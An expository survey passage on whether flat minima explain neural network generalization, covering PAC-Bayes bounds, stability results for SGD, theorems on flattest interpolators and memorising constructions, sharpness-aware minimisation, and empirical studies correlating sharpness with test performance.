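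*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) summarises the original argument for flat minima, which is based on description length. The argument is that a flat minimum tolerates rounding, so its parameters can be written with fewer digits, and a model with a shorter description is simpler and should predict better. At an exact fit, a rounding error $\delta$ in a direction of curvature $\lambda$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\lambda\delta^2$. If the curvature is a quarter as large, the rounding error can be twice as large for the same rise in loss, which saves one binary digit.

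Fan and colleagues also describe an argument about classifiers. Small changes to the weights shift the boundary between classes. If these shifts barely raise the loss, the training examples must lie some distance from the boundary, so a new example close to a training example should get the same class.

PAC-Bayes theory turns the tolerance to noise into a bound on the test error. Suppose that the loss is always between 0 and 1, and let $\theta_0$ be a point chosen before seeing the data, such as the initial parameters. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every parameter of an exact fit $\theta$. With high probability, the expected test loss of the noisy network is at most about

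$$\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)+\frac{\|\theta-\theta_0\|}{2\sigma\sqrt n},$$

plus a smaller term that also shrinks with $n$. The first term is the damage that the noise does to the training loss. A flatter minimum allows more noise for the same damage, which lowers the second term. With the best choice of $\sigma$, the bound is proportional to the cube root of the trace, so an eightfold reduction in the trace halves it.

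The bound has two weaknesses as an argument for flatness. First, it also depends on how far the parameters have moved. According to Cheng and colleagues, this is why Neyshabur and colleagues argued for considering sharpness together with a measure of complexity. Second, Wu and Su point out that the bound applies to the randomly perturbed network, not the original.

In the best-known early experiments, Keskar and colleagues (2017) found that small batches led to flatter minima and better test performance than large ones. But batch size also changes the gradient noise and the path that training takes, so this correlation does not show that flatness caused the improvement.

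### Guarantees from stability

With one example per batch, SGD can settle only at exact fits whose trace is at most $2/\eta$. Wu and Su use this limit to bound the test error of two-layer ReLU networks without biases. The inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, and the labels have no noise. If neuron $j$ has input weights $w_j$ and output weight $a_j$, the trace at an exact fit is within a constant factor of

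$$\sum_j\big(\|w_j\|^2+d\,a_j^2\big)\;\ge\;2\sqrt d\,\sum_j|a_j|\,\|w_j\| .$$

Rescaling the layers does not change the sum on the right, called the path norm, and a small path norm limits how complicated the function can be. Wu and Su prove that, for any network width, the test loss of a stable exact fit is at most of order $1/(\eta^2n)$, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem holds when there are somewhat more than $d^2$ examples. For full-batch gradient descent, whose stability limits only the top eigenvalue, the bound is $d$ times larger.

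The choice between top eigenvalue and trace matters even more in a linear model with output $\sum_ja_jb_jx_j$, where the coefficients are $a_jb_j$. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1 and there are enough examples, the top eigenvalue is close to the largest value of $a_j^2+b_j^2$, and the trace is close to the sum of these values. A low top eigenvalue therefore limits each coefficient separately, but a thousand moderate coefficients can still fit noise or chance patterns. A low trace limits the total size of the coefficients, which guarantees a low test error when the true coefficients are also small in total.

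Wu and Su tested this with 1,000 inputs, 300 examples and a true function with three nonzero coefficients. Under SGD, larger steps led to a lower trace and a much lower test error. Under full-batch descent, neither the curvature nor the test error changed much with the step size.

### A theorem about the flattest exact fits

In *Flatness and Generalization* (June 2026), Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar considered only the flattest interpolators, meaning exact fits whose trace is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Each input consists of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers, and the labels depend on a few directions in the input space, plus noise. The number of examples, $n$, equals $d$. The network has two layers, no biases and $m\ge n$ hidden neurons, and its activation function satisfies $\sigma(\alpha z)=\alpha^c\sigma(z)$ for every $\alpha>0$. The exponent $c$ is 1 for ReLU and 2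 for an activation that squares its input.

They begin by removing the effect of rescaling. Take a ReLU neuron with input weights of length 1 and output weight $a_j$. After multiplying the input weights by $\alpha$ and dividing the output weight by $\alpha$, the neuron contributes about $\tfrac12(\alpha^2+d\,a_j^2/\alpha^2)$ to the trace. The best choice, $\alpha^2=\sqrt d\,|a_j|$, gives $\sqrt d\,|a_j|$. The lowest trace that rescaling can reach is therefore about

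$$\sqrt d\,\sum_j|a_j| .$$

Vardhan and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, this is at least of order $\sqrt d$ for an exact fit. They then study a class of exact fits whose input weights are all nearly perpendicular to the directions that determine the labels. These networks predict poorly because they hardly respond to the relevant part of the input. Even after the best rescaling, their trace is at least about $n^{c/(c+1)}$ times the minimum. For ReLU this factor is $\sqrt n$. With 10,000 examples and ignoring constants, the factor is 100 for ReLU and about 460 for the squaring activation.

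The factor arises because the hidden neurons' outputs in a bad network are nearly independent of the labels. ReLU outputs are never negative, so they share a large common component across examples, and small output weights are enough to fit labels that follow it. In a bad network, the labels are instead spread evenly over all $n$ directions, as noise would be, so fitting them takes output weights about $\sqrt n$ times as large.

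This answers the rescaling objection of Dinh and colleagues, but only for the flattest fits. Rescaling can sharpen any fit that predicts well, so a high trace is never evidence of poor predictions. Rescaling can also flatten a fit that predicts badly, but only to the lowest trace that function can have, which for this class is far above the overall minimum. An intermediate trace is ambiguous. A fit with ten times the lowest trace might be a badly scaled copy of one of the flattest fits, or a well-scaled network that computes a worse function.

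Other bad fits could still be among the flattest, so Vardhan and colleagues prove a second result without assumptions about the input weights' directions. If a network of this type can represent the true function almost exactly and the labels have very little noise, an exact fit predicts well when all its output weights are at most about $1/m$ in size. The proof compares the network with the true function, whose mean square is $\psi$. Small output weights limit the network's mean squared output on new data to about $\psi$. Since the network fits every label, the average product of output and label on the training set is also about $\psi$. Each neuron contributes little to the output, so this average is nearly the same on new data. The mean squared difference between the network and the true function is then at most about $\psi+\psi-2\psi=0$.

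The conditions are strict:

- The noise must have a standard deviation below order $m^{-1/2}n^{-1/2-\varepsilon}$ for some $\varepsilon>0$. With 10,000 examples and 20,000 neurons, that is less than 0.00007 for a true function of size 1, ignoring constants. With much more noise, every exact fit is as sharp as the bad ones.
- The error bound falls no faster than $n^{-\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, ten thousand times as much data lowers it by a factor of only 2.5.
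- The proof needs a particular constant in the limit on the output weights. A fit whose largest weight is twice the limit can still be one of the flattest up to a constant factor, but the guarantee does not cover it.

Vardhan and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of input weights with a chosen correlation to the true directions, then solved for the output weights that gave the flattest exact fit to 500 examples with 100 inputs each. When the true function was a sum of five simple functions of one direction each, a lower trace went with a lower test loss for every activation they tried. With a single direction, this relationship also held for the squaring activation and for leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs, but not for ordinary ReLU. The relationship also failed when the labels depended on 50 directions, a case the theory does not cover, and the flattest fit had a high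 test loss.

### Flattest exact fits that memorise

In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (2023), Wen, Li and Ma found networks that are as flat as an exact fit can be and still predict badly on new data. Each input has $d$ coordinates, each equal to $1$ or $-1$, and its label is the product of the first two. The networks are two-layer ReLU networks with biases in the hidden layer.

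We can find a lower bound on the trace by treating the biases as weights on an extra input that always equals 1, which gives every input length $\sqrt{d+1}$. The squared length of the output gradient is the sum of one part from the output weights and one from the input weights. If the network fits a label of $1$ or $-1$, the inequality $A^2+B^2\ge2AB$ implies that this sum is at least $2\sqrt{d+1}$. The trace is the average of these squared lengths, so it is also at least $2\sqrt{d+1}$.

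Two different networks reach this minimum. One has four neurons, one for each combination of signs of the first two coordinates, and is correct on every input. The other has one neuron per training example, and each neuron is active only on its own example, so the network outputs zero on every input outside the training set. With $d=30$ and 100 examples, that is all but 100 of about a billion inputs. Both networks have the same trace because exactly one neuron is active on each training example, and the trace does not depend on what that neuron does on other inputs.

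The memorising network works only if each example is a corner of the data, so that a flat boundary can separate it from the others. The inputs here are corners of a cube, which also lie on a sphere, and Liang and colleagues used a similar construction on a sphere to fit noise. In both constructions, a neuron needs a bias to isolate one example among many. Wen and colleagues prove that, without biases, every exact fit with the lowest trace has a test error of order $d/n$, up to logarithmic factors, once there are at least about $d\log d$ examples.

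Vardhan and colleagues argue that this construction does not threaten their theorems, because $d$ Gaussian inputs in $d$ dimensions would not all be corners of the data. In fact they almost surely are. The inputs are linearly independent, so for each example $i$ there is a vector $v_i$ with $v_i\cdot x_i=1$ and $v_i\cdot x_j=-1$ for every other example $j$. The network

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_i\cdot x)$$

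fits every label with one active neuron per example, and it needs no biases. With the best rescaling its trace is $\frac2n\sum_i\|x_i\||y_i|$, and by the same inequality no exact fit has a lower one.

This network predicts badly on new data. Suppose the true function is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, the positive part of the first coordinate, which averages 0.4. Each neuron is active on only one training example but on half of all new inputs. Since $v_i$ cannot be shorter than $1/\|x_i\|$, the network's average output on new data is at least about $0.16\sqrt d$. With $d=10{,}000$ that is 16, which is 40 times the true average.

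The theorems do not cover this network because they hold with high probability for one network at a time, a limitation that Vardhan and colleagues acknowledge. Their proofs replace averages over the training examples with averages over all inputs, which is valid only if the input weights do not depend on the sample, as they do here. For $n=d=10{,}000$, the formula $\sqrt d\sum_j|a_j|$ gives a trace of at least 4,000, but the actual trace is about 80. Training also adapts the input weights to the sample, so a guarantee for trained networks would have to cover all the flattest interpolators at once. The memorising network rules out such a guarantee when there are only $n=d$ examples.

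Schliserman and colleagues (2025) constructed another flattest exact fit that predicts badly, for smooth convex losses. As Vardhan and colleagues describe it, the inputs are strings of zeros and ones, and the proof requires some coordinate to be zero in every training example, so the training data contain no useful information about that coordinate. If the coordinates are fair coin flips, this requires about $2^n$ coordinates for $n$ training examples, or roughly a thousand for ten. Vardhan and colleagues object that the losses are handcrafted and do not correspond to ordinary regression or classification.

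### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret and colleagues (2021) built a popular training method on the flat-minima hypothesis. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) aims to minimise the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the parameters, instead of the loss at the parameters themselves. Finding the highest loss exactly would take too long, so SAM takes one step of length $\rho$ uphill and uses the gradient it finds there:

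$$\tilde\theta_t=\theta_t+\rho\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal L(\theta_t)}{\|\nabla\mathcal L(\theta_t)\|},\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal L(\tilde\theta_t).$$

At an exact fit, the highest loss within a small distance $\rho$ is about $\tfrac12\rho^2$ times the sharpness. If SAM instead finds the highest loss for each example separately and averages the results, the average is about $\tfrac12\rho^2$ times the trace, because each example's Hessian has only one nonzero eigenvalue. The batch size therefore affects whether SAM favours low sharpness or a low trace.

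The model $f=ab$ with label 1 shows how SAM moves along a valley. Gradient descent with a small step size stops at the exact fit $(2,\,0.5)$. SAM's uphill step has length $\rho$ however small the gradient is, so the parameters keep moving back and forth across the valley. With $\eta=\rho=0.1$, the imbalance $a^2-b^2$ shrinks by about 0.3% per step, and the parameters drift towards the flattest fit at $(1,\,1)$.

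SAM often improves test accuracy, but this is weak evidence that flatness is the cause. Cheng and colleagues distinguish between a quantity that is useful to penalise during training and one that explains why some networks predict better than others. Their example is weight decay, which penalises the squared weights and often helps, even though rescaling can change the size of the weights without changing any prediction.

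Wen and colleagues tested the link directly by running SAM with one example per batch on their data, with $d=30$ and 100 training examples. They compared four two-layer networks, two of which used normalisation. Their simplified batch normalisation divides each neuron's output by its typical size over the training set, and their simplified layer normalisation divides each example's hidden outputs by their combined length.

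| Network | Do all the flattest exact fits predict well? | Does the network found by SAM predict well? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases | No | No |
| Biases and batch normalisation | Yes, with a suitable training set | Yes |
| Biases and layer normalisation | No | Yes |

In the network with biases, SAM reached a much flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay, but its test accuracy was much worse and began to fall further after 4,000 epochs. Lower curvature did not help there and may have done harm. With layer normalisation, the flattest exact fits again include both a memorising network and one that predicts perfectly, yet SAM found one that predicted almost perfectly. This happened even when Wen and colleagues fixed the size of the first layer's weights, so that SAM could not lower the curvature just by enlarging them. Flatness does not distinguish between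 the two kinds of fit, so something else about the training must have led SAM to the good one.

Sun and Lin (2026), in *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks*, proved a guarantee for SAM without using flatness. They study wide two-layer classifiers with smooth activations, train only the first layer, and use losses such as the logistic loss. Their main assumption is that the training loss can fall below any $\varepsilon>0$ within a distance $g(\varepsilon)$ of the initial parameters. After $T$ full-batch steps, the expected gap between test and training loss is at most of order

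$$\frac{g(1/T)^2}{n}+\frac1T .$$

When a suitable linear rule can separate the data with a clear margin, $g$ grows only logarithmically, and training for about $n$ steps gives a gap of order $1/n$ up to logarithmic factors. The proof shows that removing any one training example hardly changes the final parameters.

The theorem does not show that SAM is better than ordinary gradient descent. It requires the radius $\rho$ to be at most $1/(\eta T^2)$, which is 0.00001 for $\eta=0.1$ and 1,000 steps. It also allows $\rho=0$, which makes SAM the same as gradient descent. In the proof, a larger $\rho$ only increases the bound. Sun and Lin acknowledge that their bounds do not fully explain why SAM often performs better in practice.

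### Correlations in trained networks

Jiang and colleagues (2019) compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 trained networks. Cheng and colleagues report that two measures combining sharpness with the size of the weights had rank correlations of only 0.36 and 0.40 with the gap between training and test performance, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) tested modern architectures with a sharpness measure that allows for rescaling of the weights. According to Wen and colleagues, the tests showed no strong correlation between sharpness and test accuracy, partly because some sharp networks predicted well. Fan and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that flatter networks sometimes did worse.

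Cheng and colleagues found a closer relation when they changed the scale of the measurement. They trained groups of image classifiers to a low training loss with different settings, and looked for pairs in which one network had both lower sharpness and lower complexity than the other. They counted a pair as a contradiction if that network had the larger gap between test and training loss.

For ResNet18 classifiers without batch normalisation, trained on CIFAR-10, the first sharpness measure was the trace, adjusted for the size of each weight and used together with the norm of the parameters. Its contradiction rate was 49.5%, no better than chance, and in a linear regression higher sharpness went with a smaller gap. The second measure was how much the loss rose after adding noise to every weight with a standard deviation of half the weight's size. Its contradiction rate was 3.4%, and higher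 sharpness went with a larger gap. This more successful measure does not reflect curvature at the minimum, since the Hessian gives little information about the effect of changes this large.

The network's confidence in its predictions may explain the difference. With cross-entropy, the curvature near an exact fit falls as the outputs grow, even if the network has memorised random labels. But large noise can still flip a confident prediction. Consistent with this explanation, replacing the parameter norm with the size of the network's outputs lowered the contradiction rate to 4.1%, even with the ordinary trace. However, no combination worked well for wide residual networks without batch normalisation, where the lowest contradiction rate was 28%.

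Mason-Williams and colleagues found that common ways of improving a network often led to sharper minima. They trained ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, starting each method from the same ten sets of initial weights. They measured relative flatness and the Fisher-Rao norm, which combines the gradients of the loss with the parameters. Higher values of either measure mean a sharper minimum.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Fisher-Rao norm | Relative flatness |
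|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 100% | 80.2% | 0.127 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 3.9 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 5.6 | 4,971 |

In the last two rows, augmentation, which randomly rotates and crops the images, left some training examples misclassified, so these networks are not exact fits. Those examples, and any others with small margins, keep the curvature high. In the first four rows, the networks classified essentially every training image correctly, and SAM still raised the sharpness and the test accuracy.

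Confidence could explain part of this too, because both measures shrink as the predicted probabilities approach 1. The baseline networks' confidence matched their test accuracy least well. The experiment does not separate the effect of confidence from that of a change in the geometry of the outputs.

The pattern also varied between data sets. On CIFAR-100, weight decay made the networks sharper and slightly less accurate. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, SAM lowered both sharpness measures computed there, and accuracy rose from 50.3% to 53.7%. Among CIFAR-10 networks trained without regularisation, flatter ones had smaller gaps between training and test accuracy, but those trained with augmentation and SAM showed no such relation. Pooling different kinds of network can therefore create or reverse a correlation.

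In a simpler experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained networks to separate two rings of points. Networks trained on rings that were closer together were sharper, but still classified every training and test point correctly. Random labels made the networks even sharper and generally lowered their test accuracy. A network with an intricate boundary between classes tends to be sharp, whether the true pattern requires that boundary or the network has fitted noise.

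Fan and colleagues compared networks trained on different amounts of data. They measured flatness by moving the parameters in 500 random directions until the training loss passed a threshold, and used the distances to estimate the volume of the low-loss region. When the loss was measured on 60 MNIST digits, networks trained on those digits alone had a larger volume than networks trained on all 60,000, although both fitted the 60 digits. The flatter networks had a test accuracy of about 68%, compared with about 98% for the sharper ones.

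When the training set stayed the same, larger volumes went with better test accuracy, as usual. Smaller batches and SAM increased both, and adding wrongly labelled examples decreased both. Fan and colleagues also trained networks on modular arithmetic for 5,000 epochs instead of 500. The training loss barely changed and the volume shrank steadily, but the test accuracy rose sharply.
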